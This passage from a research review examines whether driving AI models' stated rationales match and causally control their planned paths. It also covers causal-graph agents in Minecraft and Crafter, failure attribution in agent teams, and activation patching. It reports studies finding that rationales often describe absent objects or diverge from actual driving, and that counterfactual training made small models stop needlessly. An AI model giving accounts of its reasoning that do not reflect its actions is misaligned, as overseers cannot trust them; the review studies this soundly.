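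Driving fine-tuning therefore seems to lower scores by 2 to 34 points, though the models in each pair don't match exactly. RecogDrive, for example, started from an older version of InternVL than the one in the comparison. Chembu and colleagues suspect that Alpamayo's consistency reward caused its large loss by discouraging any reasoning that did not fit an ordinary path. OpenREAD, whose training rewarded correct answers separately from the path, lost much less. The hypothesis is based on three models, and nobody has tested it by retraining one with a different reward. Another possible explanation is that training Alpamayo 1.5 to write one-sentence rationales made it less likely to answer questions.

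### Good answers and good paths

Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions had almost no correlation with path error in the original scenes (r = −0.1). With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5, so this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. Still, good answers don't guarantee accurate paths, or vice versa. UniDrive-VLA, for example, predicted the most accurate paths, with an average error of 0.68 metres, but came seventh on the questions.

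The 1,000 reference paths test whether a model changes its path when the question changes the scene, such as by turning a traffic light red. ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 99% of cases. WiseAD did best, changing its path in the right direction in 49% of cases, although it had scored below chance on the questions. Several other models reacted too strongly.

The benchmark also has limits. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, drafted the causal graphs, and people reviewed them all and corrected 46%. Most corrections changed a thing's causal role, typically from cause to distractor. Few errors seem to remain, since a later check of 365 questions found mistakes in less than 1%. The reference paths are a bigger problem. No one can record what the driver would have done if a green light had been red, so software generated these paths and checked them for collisions and for leaving the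 road. A model that brakes earlier than the reference path may have a large error even if it drives well.

### Do the words match the path?

Comparisons across models cannot show whether a particular model does what its rationale describes. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, examined 150 rationales and paths from Alpamayo 1.5. They judged a third of the rationales unreliable, usually because the model had described something that was absent or unsupported by the images. Rationales about following the car ahead were reliable in 40 of 52 cases, but those about changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42.

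Of the 100 reliable rationales, 26 did not match the path. The path was unsafe in seven of those 26 cases, compared with two of the 74 cases where the rationale matched. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning sign, whatever its cause.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) used a simpler check. They took every rationale that mentioned going left or right and looked at which side the path ended on.

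| Model | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|
| AutoVLA, on familiar types of scene | 187 of 202 |
| AutoVLA, on a second dataset | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 71 of 155 |

Both Alpamayo models did about as well as a coin toss, but this check probably makes them look worse than they are. Their rationales often describe small sideways movements, such as a nudge left around a parked car. If the road bends to the right, the car can nudge left within its lane and still end up to the right of where it started. Because a curve can look like a lane change in raw coordinates, Yu and colleagues measured each path against the lane. They found that the rationale matched the driving in 74% of cases, though they included decisions about speed and left out unreliable rationales.

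### Changing the rationale

Agreement between a model's stated reasoning and its driving doesn't show that the reasoning determines the driving. *More Than Meets the Eye? (2025)* was an early attempt to go beyond this association. It proposed that driving models plan from shortcuts in their text inputs and bypass their own reasoning. According to Manalu and colleagues, it compared separate models trained with and without rationales, images and background text. Models trained without rationales still planned well, but those trained without background text planned worse. This shows that a model can learn to plan well without a rationale, but it doesn't show whether a model that writes one uses it to plan.

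Researchers can test this by replacing a trained model's rationale and having it plan again from the same images. Chembu and colleagues did this in one scene, where the car was accelerating through a green light. They gave four models five rationales, each calling for a different action: watching for a pedestrian, braking for a red light, accelerating, turning left and turning right.

The five paths were nearly identical when the models had the camera images. When the researchers hid the images, OpenREAD's paths began to differ, and they differed more when the model also had no information about the car's recent motion. Alpamayo 1.5's path never changed with the rationale. The other two models, both general-purpose, produced meaningless paths without the images.

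One scene is very little evidence. This one is also not ideal, because a rationale about a red light conflicts with a plainly visible green light, which a sensible driver would trust. The lack of response to "turn left" and "turn right" is harder to explain this way.

Manalu and colleagues ran a much larger test on four driving models, using 349 events from one dataset and 799 scenes from another. They edited each model's rationale in several ways and measured how far its path moved. A model might react to any change in wording, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. They compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras.

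Suppose changing "stop for the pedestrian" to "keep going" moves the path by an average of 0.9 metres, a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 metres, and blanking the cameras moves it by 3 metres. The effect of the changed meaning is 0.6 metres, or 20% of the camera effect. The real results, as percentages of each model's camera effect, were:

| Edit to the rationale | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
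|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 26% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | 17% | 8% | 1% | 3% |
| Use a decision from another scene | 4% | 1% | 2% | 14% |
| Rewrite the decision | 10% | −1% | 15% | 19% |
| Negate the decision | 1% | 4% | 3% | 18% |

The paths planned by AutoVLA and ORION changed more when the text was removed than when its meaning was changed. Alpamayo 1.5's path changed clearly with all three changes of meaning but hardly at all when the text was removed. Alpamayo-R1's path changed strongly only when the decision was rewritten. According to Manalu and colleagues, the version of Alpamayo-R1 they tested has the same architecture as Alpamayo 1.5 but was trained without reinforcement learning. That fits the idea that reinforcement learning made the path depend more on the rationale, although they did not test the rewards separately.

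AutoVLA shows why we need to test separately whether a model's path agrees with its stated reasoning and whether the path depends on that reasoning. The path nearly always ended on the side named in the reasoning, but changing the decision in the text had a fairly small effect on the path. The images and driving instructions probably determined both the stated decision and the path.

Manalu and colleagues conclude that the coupling between stated reasoning and driving is weak, because changing the meaning of the reasoning had at most about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. But that is a harsh standard, since blanking the cameras can send the car almost anywhere, while changing "nudge right" to "nudge left" should move it by a metre or two at most. For Alpamayo 1.5, rewriting the decision moved the end of the path by about 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, which is a large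 change on the road. A better measure would be whether the path changed in the way the new text required, which distance alone does not show.

Text can control movement much more strongly in other systems. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions (2026)* reports that a robot model given a corrupted instruction succeeded in 11.5% of trials, and that adding a correct chain of reasoning to the same instruction raised this to 59.3%.

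### More caution, whatever the cause

A rationale can also change driving without directing attention to the right cause. Oh and Lee (2026) investigated this in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*. They trained five small models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on videos with and without accidents. Each model had to describe what happened and then choose whether to stop, slow down or keep its speed. One version of each model also learned to write a counterfactual before choosing, explaining how the accident would not have happened without its cause. This kind of counterfactual is closer to what Pearl means by the term than Counterfactual VLA's question about a future plan.

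The table shows how often each model's first answer was right on videos where the correct decision was to stop and on videos where it was to keep going.

| Model | Stop, without counterfactuals | Stop, with | Keep, without | Keep, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 20.4% | 26.2% | 78.0% | 67.2% |
| InternVL2-2B | 17.3% | 26.5% | 83.2% | 78.8% |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 20.1% | 27.8% | 74.3% | 73.8% |
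| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 21.7% | 45.7% | 59.3% | 45.1% |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 16.9% | 30.0% | 69.7% | 53.8% |

All five models became better at stopping when they should and worse at keeping their speed when they should. On ordinary videos without accidents, Qwen2.5-VL-3B chose to stop or slow down 69% of the time after training, up from 25%. The pattern persisted after reinforcement learning in both models on which Oh and Lee tested it. The training had mostly shifted the models from one kind of error to the other, much as visual contrastive decoding shifted answers towards "yes".

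To test whether the models had learned to identify the cause of each collision, Oh and Lee edited the frames that preceded it. They removed either the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object, or part of the background, and counted how often the decision changed.

| Removed from the video | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, without counterfactuals | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with | VideoLLaMA2-7B, without | VideoLLaMA2-7B, with |
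|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cause of the accident | 45.7% | 52.4% | 43.4% | 50.8% |
| An irrelevant object | 45.7% | 54.6% | 39.6% | 51.9% |
| Part of the background | 45.8% | 51.9% | 41.4% | 51.3% |

People changed their decisions mainly when the cause disappeared. The models changed theirs about equally often in all three cases, with or without counterfactual training. The models' decisions also seem to have been very unstable, since removing some background should hardly ever change a decision. Models this small may not have understood the videos well enough for any kind of rationale to help.

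Oh and Lee suggest that the models learned a shortcut in language, but their follow-up test makes it unlikely that alarming words alone explain the extra caution. When they added text about a hazard to ordinary videos, the models with counterfactual training chose to stop or slow down less often than when the added text was neutral.

The same shift could make counterfactual training look better than it is on standard driving tests. Oh and Lee trained models on an existing counterfactual driving dataset and found that the share of paths with a sideways movement of at least half a metre fell from 6.6% to 1.9%. In scenes where the human driver made such a movement, the share fell from 18.9% to 5.6%. Most recorded driving is straight ahead, so a model that rarely turns or changes lanes can still have a low average error.

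### How the results fit together

The studies disagree partly because they tested different models, and partly because a rationale can play different roles.

| Role of the rationale | Evidence | Models |
|---|---|---|
| The path ignores it | Contradictory rationales in one scene | Alpamayo 1.5, OpenREAD and two general-purpose models |
| Having some text matters more than its meaning | Edited rationales | AutoVLA and ORION |
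| It makes decisions more cautious in general | Training with and without counterfactuals | Five small models |
| The path responds to the stated decision | Edited rationales | Alpamayo 1.5 and, less consistently, Alpamayo-R1 |

Only the results for Alpamayo 1.5 conflict directly. Manalu and colleagues found that the rationale had a clear average effect over hundreds of scenes, while Chembu and colleagues found no effect in one scene. The larger study deserves more weight, and an average effect is compatible with no effect in a single scene. Yu and colleagues also cite VLADriveBench, a simulator study in which editing the rationale changed Alpamayo 1.5's actions but not ORION's. In another study they cite, sensor disturbances changed Alpamayo-R1's path 5.3 times as much when they also changed its rationale as when they didn't. This is weaker evidence that the rationale affects driving, because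 a large disturbance could change both the rationale and the path directly.

None of these experiments shows that the specific cause in a rationale affects the path. Manalu and colleagues changed the decision, sometimes along with its cause. To isolate the effect of the cause, they would have to keep the decision to slow down and change only the cause, for example from a speed bump to a child near the road. A model that used the cause should slow down more for the child.

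They did test whether rationales respond to the scene, by removing from the camera images the object that a model had named as important. The new rationales no longer mentioned it, which is encouraging. But the paths did not always follow the new rationales. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 had planned to nudge right around a stopped truck. Without the truck, it wrote that it would nudge left, but its path stayed about the same. Even when the path does change, the images may have changed it directly rather than through the rationale. Researchers could check this by removing a pedestrian from the images while keeping the old rationale about the pedestrian. If the car still braked, the rationale would be responsible.

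Foutter and colleagues tried to strengthen the connection between stated reasoning and driving through training. They built a critic that checks whether each step follows from the one before, starting with the images and continuing through the scene description, justification, decision and path. After training with the critic's scores as a reward, their model responded 1.6 times as well as a leading driving model to artificially edited scenes. In one such scene, a fallen tree blocks the lane, and the car should change lanes only if the tree is there. The researchers acknowledge that a model could pass every check and still compute its path some other way, so the result supports the training method more than the claim that stated reasoning controls the driving.

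Making the path depend entirely on the rationale would also be risky while rationales remain unreliable, because the model would carry out any unsafe manoeuvre its rationale called for. Of the 150 rationales that Yu and colleagues examined, seven called for an unsafe manoeuvre, such as moving left to overtake when a car was coming the other way.

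## Do agents plan better with an explicit causal model?

A driving model can generate a rationale that includes the right cause and still plan its path on some other basis. This mismatch is less likely in an agent that plans from a causal graph, because the graph supplies the steps of the plan. Researchers have built several such agents, mostly for computer games.

Gupta, Gong and colleagues (2024) make the general case for explicit causal models in *The Essential Role of Causality in Foundation World Models for Embodied AI*. Embodied agents, such as robots, need world models that correctly predict what their actions will do, but today's large models learn mainly by observation. In one of their examples, the model of a robot putting away a cup should predict that the cup will break if the robot doesn't open the drawer first, and that the cup's colour makes no difference. Recordings labelled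 with actions are scarce but internet video is plentiful, so they expect that learning from both will require causal methods.

Gupta and colleagues' position paper contains no experiments, and they concede that standard causal methods suit robots poorly. Cameras do not supply ready-made variables, the assumptions are often untestable, and each causal problem tends to need its own analysis. They therefore want researchers to judge causal models more by experiment, since an agent can act and check its predictions. The theorems on world models do not establish whether giving an agent a causal graph helps.

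### When is an action an intervention?

Most world models learn the probability of the next state given the current state and the action. Yu and Inamura (2026), in *Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence*, distinguish this from the probability given the state and do(action), which a planner needs. The two are equal if nothing outside the model's inputs affects both the choice of action and its result. This condition holds when an agent acts at random or decides only from the state that the model also receives, but it often fails for data logged from someone else's decisions.

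Suppose a robot learns to carry cups from recordings of a human operator. Half the cups are full. The operator can feel a cup's weight, but the recordings do not include it.

| Cup | Operator grips firmly | Dropped with loose grip | Dropped with firm grip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 90% of the time | 40% | 20% |
| Empty | 10% of the time | 10% | 5% |

In the recordings, firmly held cups fall 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 5% = 18.5% of the time, and loosely held ones 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 10% = 13%. A planner that relied on these figures would choose the loose grip. But if the robot held every cup loosely, it would drop 25% of them, against 12.5% with a firm grip. It could find this out by trying both grips at random, though it would drop some cups in the process. It could also use a planner that allows for hidden confounders. *Causal Artificial Intelligence for Robust Robot Reasoning under Uncertainty*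 (Cannizzaro, 2025) extends a standard method for planning with incomplete information in this way.

### How ADAM learns a causal graph

ADAM, an agent from Shanghai AI Laboratory, gets its causal knowledge by experiment. Unlike the laboratory's SafeWork-R1, it uses an explicit causal graph. It plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools that give access to better materials. Getting a diamond takes a long chain of such steps. Yu and Lu (2025), in *ADAM*, replaced the names of the actions with letters, so the agent has to find out what each one does:

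1. It starts a game with every item it has seen so far, takes the action, and records which items it used up and which it gained. It repeats this several times.
2. A language model, GPT-4-turbo, reads the records and proposes which items the action requires and which it produces.
3. The agent starts a game with only the proposed causes. If the product never appears, something is missing, and the language model has to guess again.
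4. The agent removes the proposed causes one at a time. If it can still get the product without an item, it deletes that item's arrow.
5. It adds the result to its graph. New items make new actions possible, and the process starts again.

For instance, the language model may list a log and a crafting table as requirements for making planks. The agent fails to make planks without the log but succeeds without the table, so only the arrow from the log is kept. Step 4 is a real intervention, do(table = 0), and its result does not depend on the language model's assumptions about Minecraft.

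The test can go wrong in two ways. First, some actions often fail by chance. If mining yields ore on only 30% of attempts, five failures in a row happen 17% of the time even when the missing item is irrelevant, so the agent needs many repeats. Second, some items can substitute for each other. If either of two pickaxes can mine coal, the agent can still mine it after losing one. An agent that tested removing each one separately from the full list would delete both arrows and conclude that it needed no pickaxe.

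To carry out a task, ADAM gives a language model the graph and a list of the items it holds. The language model breaks the task into steps, then chooses each action in a separate call, using a record of past actions and a vision-language model's description of the screen. Yu and Lu do not base the plan on the graph alone, because actions can fail or have side effects.

### What the graph was worth

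The usual measure of a graph's accuracy is the number of arrows one would have to add, delete or reverse to correct it. An empty graph scores 32 here.

| Method | Errors in the graph |
|---|---|
| ADAM | 2 |
| Reflexion or AutoGPT, with ADAM's two simplifications | 4 |
| CDHRL, an earlier causal method | 10 |
| ADAM without the two simplifications | 19 |
| Reflexion or AutoGPT alone | 24 |

Two simplifications account for most of ADAM's accuracy. It studies one action at a time and rules out causes that come after their effects. Reflexion and AutoGPT, two language-model agents that do not test causes by intervention, came close to ADAM once they had the same simplifications. Yu and Lu say that competing methods had at least 30% errors or omissions, but 4 errors out of 32 is 12.5%.

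ADAM also does not learn entirely "from scratch". Its prompt states that smelting needs a furnace, and a worked example states that crafting needs a crafting table.

For the tasks themselves, the main baseline was VOYAGER, a language-model agent that relies on prior knowledge of Minecraft and detailed feedback from the game. The table gives the average number of steps, with successes out of three trials in brackets. For the altered game, Yu and Lu changed the crafting recipes.

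| Agent | Iron tool, ordinary game | Diamond, ordinary game | Stone tool, altered game | Diamond, altered game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOYAGER | 27 (3) | 113 (2) | 152 (2) | never (0) |
| VOYAGER, told the goals | 24 (3) | 75 (2) | 176 (1) | never (0) |
| ADAM | 53 (3) | 68 (3) | 52 (3) | 109 (2) |
| ADAM, several games at once | 29 (3) | 34 (3) | 31 (3) | 61 (2) |

In the ordinary game, causal learning helped little. VOYAGER made iron tools sooner than ADAM did. ADAM's reported 2.2-fold speed-up in getting diamonds compares 75 steps with the 34 it took when playing several games at once. It took 68 steps when playing one game at a time.

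The altered game is the better test, because remembered recipes are wrong there. ADAM still got diamonds in two out of three trials, and no other agent even made an iron tool. However, VOYAGER was handicapped by its feedback, which lists the missing ingredients when it fails to make something. Yu and Lu kept this feedback in the altered game even though it might no longer match the recipes. The other baselines had not made iron tools in the ordinary game either. So the experiment shows that an agent can plan with causes it discovered itself, but it probably overstates ADAM's advantage over a language-model agent with accurate feedback.

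### A planner that asks "what if not?"

ADAM uses experiments to correct a language model's guesses about causes. *Counterfactual Planning for Generalizable Agents’ Actions* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses such guesses without checking them against the environment. Its agent plays Crafter, a two-dimensional game with 22 goals, modelled on Minecraft. Before each move, a "state causality evaluator" prompts a language model to list the things in the scene that matter for the task and to draw arrows between them, such as one from a skeleton to the player's health. The agent then receives this graph along with the state.

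The second component, the What-If-Not reward, does use the game. Its name suggests removing some factor from the scene, but what it changes is the action. In a copy of the game, the agent tries waiting, doing the opposite, and doing something at random. If r is the reward for the planned action and r′ the reward for an alternative, the score is the average over the three alternatives of

σ(r − r′), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

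If the planned action earns 1 and the alternatives earn 0, 0 and 1, the score is (0.73 + 0.73 + 0.5)/3 = 0.65, and the agent goes ahead. If the planned action earns 0 instead, the score is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.27)/3 = 0.42, and the agent reconsiders, as it does for any score of 0.5 or below. If no action earns anything immediately, the score is exactly 0.5, so the agent has to reconsider even a good step towards distant iron. The comparison covers only one move, which limits how much it can help with long plans.

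The overall score in Crafter is a geometric mean of the success rates, which favours agents that manage every goal sometimes. With two goals, succeeding half the time at both scores 50, while always succeeding at one and never at the other scores about 9. After a million steps of play, the results were:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Graph and What-If-Not reward | 20.4 |
| Graph only | 17.8 |
| What-If-Not reward only | 16.4 |
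| Neither | 15.6 |

The version with neither component varied by about 1.7 points between runs, so the reward alone made no clear difference. The two components together gained 4.8 points. After five million steps, the full method scored 36.1, compared with 33.6 for an earlier agent with fixed causal knowledge. But at one million steps, Achievement Distillation, which has no causal graph, scored slightly higher than the full method, at 21.8. SPRING, which learns about the game from a paper on it, scored 27.3 with no training. Human experts score about 50.

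Fu and colleagues attribute the gain to causal structure, but it could also come from the graph showing the agent which objects matter, as a plain list would. Shuffling the graph's arrows while keeping the same objects would distinguish between these explanations.

### Causal graphs for office workflows

Language-model agents also carry out business tasks, such as retrieving data, checking it and writing a report. For these tasks, *Toward Causal-Visual Programming* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a user supply the causal graph by drawing arrows between the modules of a workflow. At each module, the agent may consider only information from that module's direct causes. In *CausalPlan* (2025), by contrast, agents in a cooperative game use a learned graph.

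Their experiment tests classifiers rather than an agent or a workflow. They generated data in which one variable causes the outcome and another only correlates with it, then reversed that correlation in the test data. A classifier that used both variables fell from 93.8% accuracy to 70.0%. One that used only the cause stayed at 94.4%, close to the 95% maximum possible when 5% of labels are wrong. The correlated variable plays the same role as the metal token on the X-ray, and the result follows from the set-up. The experiment doesn't address the difficult questions of whether a business user could draw a correct graph and whether a language model would follow it.

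### Learning from altered cases

Counterfactuals can also help a model reconsider its answers. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) presents CF-Evolve, a method with three parts built on the same language model. A Solver answers a question from evidence, such as a patient's record. A Proposer then alters the case or its interpretation and explains what this implies for the answer, and a Verifier checks the proposal against reference works. If the proposal passes, the Solver receives it and answers the original question again. The method trains only the Proposer.

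In one case, a patient had severe acidosis, and the Solver put the probability of death at 0.85. The counterfactual was that the acidosis might come from a reversible metabolic problem instead of continuing shock. The Solver then lowered its estimate to 0.14, and the patient had survived.

The change in accuracy equals the share of wrong answers corrected minus the share of right answers made wrong, so Han and colleagues train the Proposer to leave right answers alone. On DiagnosisArena, a set of diagnosis questions, a Proposer trained on 400 examples corrected 36 wrong answers and spoiled seven right ones. With 533 examples, it again corrected 36 but spoiled none. The table gives accuracy before and after for three Solvers.

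| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B | MedGemma 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 34.8% → 66.7% | 30.4% → 61.6% | 37.7% → 63.0% |
| Checking facts | 54.5% → 61.9% | 59.0% → 63.2% | 57.1% → 58.9% |
| Business questions | 61.4% → 63.4% | 42.1% → 51.7% | 35.9% → 47.6% |

The gains in diagnosis are very large, but it is hard to say how much of them comes from counterfactuals. Training the Proposer on the multiple-choice tests also teaches it to predict the right answer, so its advice could help the Solver even without counterfactuals. A fair comparison would be a Proposer trained on the same questions to give advice without counterfactuals. For predicting deaths in hospital, fine-tuning the Solver worked about as well as adding a trained Proposer, although fine-tuning used 41,886 examples and the Proposer about 3,000.

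The "self-evolving" part of CF-Evolve stores accepted counterfactuals for use on later questions. This raised accuracy on new business questions from 56.5% to 57.6%, a gain that could be due to chance. Han and colleagues say they do not estimate a structural causal model, so CF-Evolve is an implicit causal method. Its tests also involve answering questions, not planning a sequence of actions.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

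When a team of agents fails at a long task, its developers often ask a language model to read the log and find the step that needs fixing. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best such method identified the right step only about 14% of the time on Who&When, a benchmark for locating these mistakes. Part of the problem is the benchmark. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 of its cases and found the official answer doubtful in 14. Agents often try several approaches in one session, each with its own mistake, so the failure may not come from a single step.

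Some methods ask the language model to think counterfactually about the log, as *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) does in its prompt, but the answer is still a guess. DoVer tests its guesses. It splits the log into separate attempts and has a language model suggest what went wrong in each. It then edits the plan or an instruction at the point of the suspected error and reruns the team from there three times.

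| Tasks | Reruns that succeeded | Guesses confirmed | Guesses refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 17.6% | 15% | 14% | 67% |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 17.6% | 16% | 21% | 58% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 27.5% | 35% | 24% | 29% |

The remaining guesses were partly confirmed. On a set of mathematics problems, 49% of reruns succeeded. Many tests were inconclusive because the agents could not carry out the edited instruction. One web-browsing agent was told to go to the bottom of a page but had no tool for doing so. After the researchers added that tool and fixed the handling of PDF files, DoVer solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

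A successful rerun does not prove that the edited step caused the failure. Good advice late in a task can make up for an earlier mistake. A language model's output also varies between runs, so a rerun with no edit might succeed too. The main results of Ma and colleagues don't include unedited reruns for comparison. *CausalFlow* (2026) has the same problem, which is made worse by counting a step as a cause if any one of several replacements leads to success. If reruns succeed 20% of the time regardless of the edit, at least one of five will succeed 67% of the time.

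Shah's Causal Agent Replay builds in the comparison by having the same model choose a step again, with nothing else changed, and rerunning everything after it many times. Suppose a customer-service agent looks up an order, decides to give an improper refund, and issues it. Suppose also that it would make that decision 30% of the time when given the same message.

- Redoing the lookup also redoes the decision, so the bad refund happens in 30% of reruns.
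- Redoing the decision gives 30% too.
- Redoing the final step changes nothing, because the agent has already decided, and the refund happens every time.

The lookup and the decision appear equally responsible. Shah's rule is to blame the latest step that still makes a clear difference when repeated, which here is the decision.

Some failures need two mistakes. Suppose each of two steps goes wrong 30% of the time and the task fails only if both do. After a failed run, redoing both steps lowers the chance of failure from 100% to 9%, a drop of 91 points. If each step is credited with the drop from rerunning the task from that step onward, the first gets 91 points and the second gets 70, for a total of 161, which is more than the whole drop. Shah's second method instead uses Shapley values, which average each step's contribution over every possible order of holding the steps fixed. The correct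 share is 45.5 points for each step, and the method estimated 44 and 45.

Those tests used tiny artificial models with known answers, and the demonstrations used mock tools. *AgenTracer* (2025) applies the idea on a larger scale, but uses it to train a model to find the decisive error in a failed run from its log. It creates the training data by correcting steps in failed runs and inserting faults into successful ones, which produces more than 2,000 labelled failures.

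### What experiments cost outside games

All the methods that test causes need to run the same situation more than once. This is easy in Minecraft, where ADAM can restart the game with any set of items, run several copies, and describe its world with a few dozen items that it either has or lacks. A household robot cannot undo breaking a cup, and a hospital cannot withhold a drug to see whether an arrow belongs in the graph. They also don't start with a list of variables. Even in a game, the number of tests grows quickly if causes can substitute for each other. Removing ten items one at a time takes ten tests, but trying every combination takes 1,024.

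Software lies somewhere in between, because developers can copy a program and its files but cannot unsend an email or reverse a payment. Shah leaves real tools with side effects out of scope. Ma and colleagues had to collect new runs because a replay needs the saved state at each step, which the published logs of failed runs lacked. Adding the ability to save and restore states took considerable engineering. This effort may well be acceptable for diagnosing a serious failure, but it is harder to justify before every action.

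### When the graph is wrong

If ADAM's graph lacked the arrow from furnace to iron, the agent would try to smelt without a furnace and fail. An unnecessary arrow would make it collect something it did not need. ADAM's experiments remove unnecessary arrows well, but they can only detect that a cause is missing, so the language model must propose it. When Yu and Lu replaced GPT-4-turbo with the weaker Llama-2-70B, the number of cases in which ADAM found the correct causes fell from 35 out of 35 to 23, and to 16 in the altered game.

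*From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) describes a similar asymmetry in graphs that determine only the order of an agent's tasks. If an arrow is missing, a task starts without its input, which an automatic check can detect. An unnecessary arrow makes one task wait for another, but this produces no error.

When a causal graph restricts what an agent may consider, a mistake in the graph can be worse than having no graph. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, drawing the arrow from the wrong variable would have forced the classifier to rely entirely on that misleading variable. It would then have been wrong on most of the test data, while the classifier with no graph scored 70%.

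None of these studies gave a planner a deliberately damaged graph to see how much worse it did. This would be easy to test in Minecraft by deleting or adding a few arrows in ADAM's finished graph and counting the extra steps. The closest existing experiment reversed InfluenceField's learned influences, but that model answers questions about videos and does not act.

A graph can also become wrong after the agent has learned it. Yu and Inamura note that causal reinforcement learning typically assumes a fixed causal structure, and they propose agents that keep revising theirs, though so far only as a concept. ADAM tests an action when it first becomes available, and its published procedure has no step for retesting old arrows. VOYAGER's results suggest how much outdated knowledge can slow an agent. It needed 8 steps to make a wooden tool in the ordinary game and 95 in the altered one, while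 ADAM went from 23 to 28. The experiment does not separate the effect of the feedback from that of recipes the language model remembered.

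## Can experiments on a model's internals show why it acts?

Anyone can read ADAM's causal graph, but most AI systems have no such graph. Whatever they have learned about causes is stored in billions of numbers that nobody chose individually, so researchers have to experiment on these systems to find out why they acted as they did. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* that neural networks are unusually well suited to such experiments because they are completely closed and controlled systems. Researchers can record every internal value, set any value they like, and rerun the same input with the same random noise. This avoids the unobserved confounders that trouble most causal research. The hard part is finding a description of those values that is true and simple enough to understand.

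### Activation patching

Activation patching copies internal values from one run of a network into another. Swann, Papillon and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*, used it on three robot models: π0.5, MolmoBot and MolmoAct2. Take a scene with an apple on the left and a banana on the right:

1. Run the model with the instruction "Pick up the apple" and record the path it plans.
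2. Run it on the same scene with "Pick up the banana" and the same random noise. Record the path and the internal values.
3. Run the apple instruction again, but replace the values at one place in the network with those from the banana run.
4. Measure how far the path has moved towards the banana path.

The effect size E is

E = (patched − apple) · (banana − apple) / |banana − apple|²,

where each word stands for the path from that run. E is 0 if the patch has no effect in the direction of the banana and 1 if the path moves all the way. To simplify, suppose each path is just an end point in centimetres. The apple run ends at (−20, 0), the banana run at (20, 0) and the patched run at (4, 6). The patch moved the end point by (24, 6), and the full difference is (40, 0), so E = (24 × 40 + 6 × 0) / 40² = 0.6. The 6 centimetres of forward movement do not count. Swann and colleagues therefore measured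 the total displacement as well, and the same layers stood out.

In these models, the action expert, which plans the movement, reads from the vision-language part at every layer. Patching what MolmoBot's action expert reads at layer 24 gave an E of over 0.5, while most of the other 35 connections had little effect. Most of the influence in π0.5 and MolmoAct2 also passed through one to three neighbouring layers.

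Swann and colleagues then tested whether those layers were enough. A MolmoBot trained with only three of its 36 connections succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 simulated trials, against 46.9% for the original, and needed a third less computation. When they adapted the existing model to use a single connection, it succeeded 44.5% of the time with layer 24 and 17.8% with layer 12. Patching had correctly identified layers that could support the model's performance, but the original model also uses others. When the researchers patched every connection except the strongest three, the arm still moved appreciably towards the other object.

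Activation patching is a form of causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate step, the mediator, from the part that does not. Here the instruction is the cause, the path is the outcome and the patched values are the mediator. Patching banana values into the apple run measures the indirect effect. To measure the direct effect, researchers would give the banana instruction and hold the mediator at its apple values. Rewriting a driving model's rationale while keeping the camera images the same is the same kind of experiment, with text as the mediator.

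Each patch needs its own run, so researchers often use a faster approximation called attribution patching. It multiplies the change in an internal value by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output responds to small changes in that value. The estimate can be badly wrong when the response is curved. If the output is the square of a value that changes from 0 to 1, the gradient at 0 is 0, so the predicted effect is 0, but the true effect is 1. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) compared the two methods on 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations. The approximation closely matched real patching for the robot model GR00T N1.7 but not for π0.5.

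### Information that a network has but does not use

An older method, probing, trains a small classifier to predict something, such as which object the instruction named, from a network's internal values. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present in those values. But suppose a network adds two numbers, and one of its neurons also stores a third number that no later computation uses. A probe will find the third number, although changing it would not affect the output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues constructed such a network to show that probes cannot measure causal roles.

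Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, decoded the information linking words to objects in robot models with over 99% accuracy. They concluded that the fault lay later, in the pathway to action. If so, more training in recognising objects might do little good.

The size of an internal change is also a poor guide to its effect. When Wulff and Cangelosi reversed direction words such as "left", the overall pattern of internal values in GR00T's action part changed little, yet the reversal had some of the largest effects on its output. Both models reacted comparatively little when the instruction named an object that was not in the scene. Wulff and Cangelosi note that their measurements show where language influences the action, not whether the model interprets the language correctly.

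### Causal abstraction

Patching can show that a layer matters without showing what it computes. Researchers can study the computation itself with causal abstraction, in which they propose a simple causal model of it and test whether the network behaves like that model under matching interventions.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that it first computes x + y, stores the result at a certain place, and then adds z. To test this, researchers run the network on (1, 2, 3) and on (2, 4, 7), then rerun the first input with the stored values from the second. If that place holds x + y, the output should be 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Other hypotheses predict other outputs:

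| What the place holds | Predicted output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 |
| x | 7 |
| y | 8 |
| x + y | 9 |
| z | 10 |
| x + z | 11 |
| y + z | 12 |
| x + y + z | 13 |

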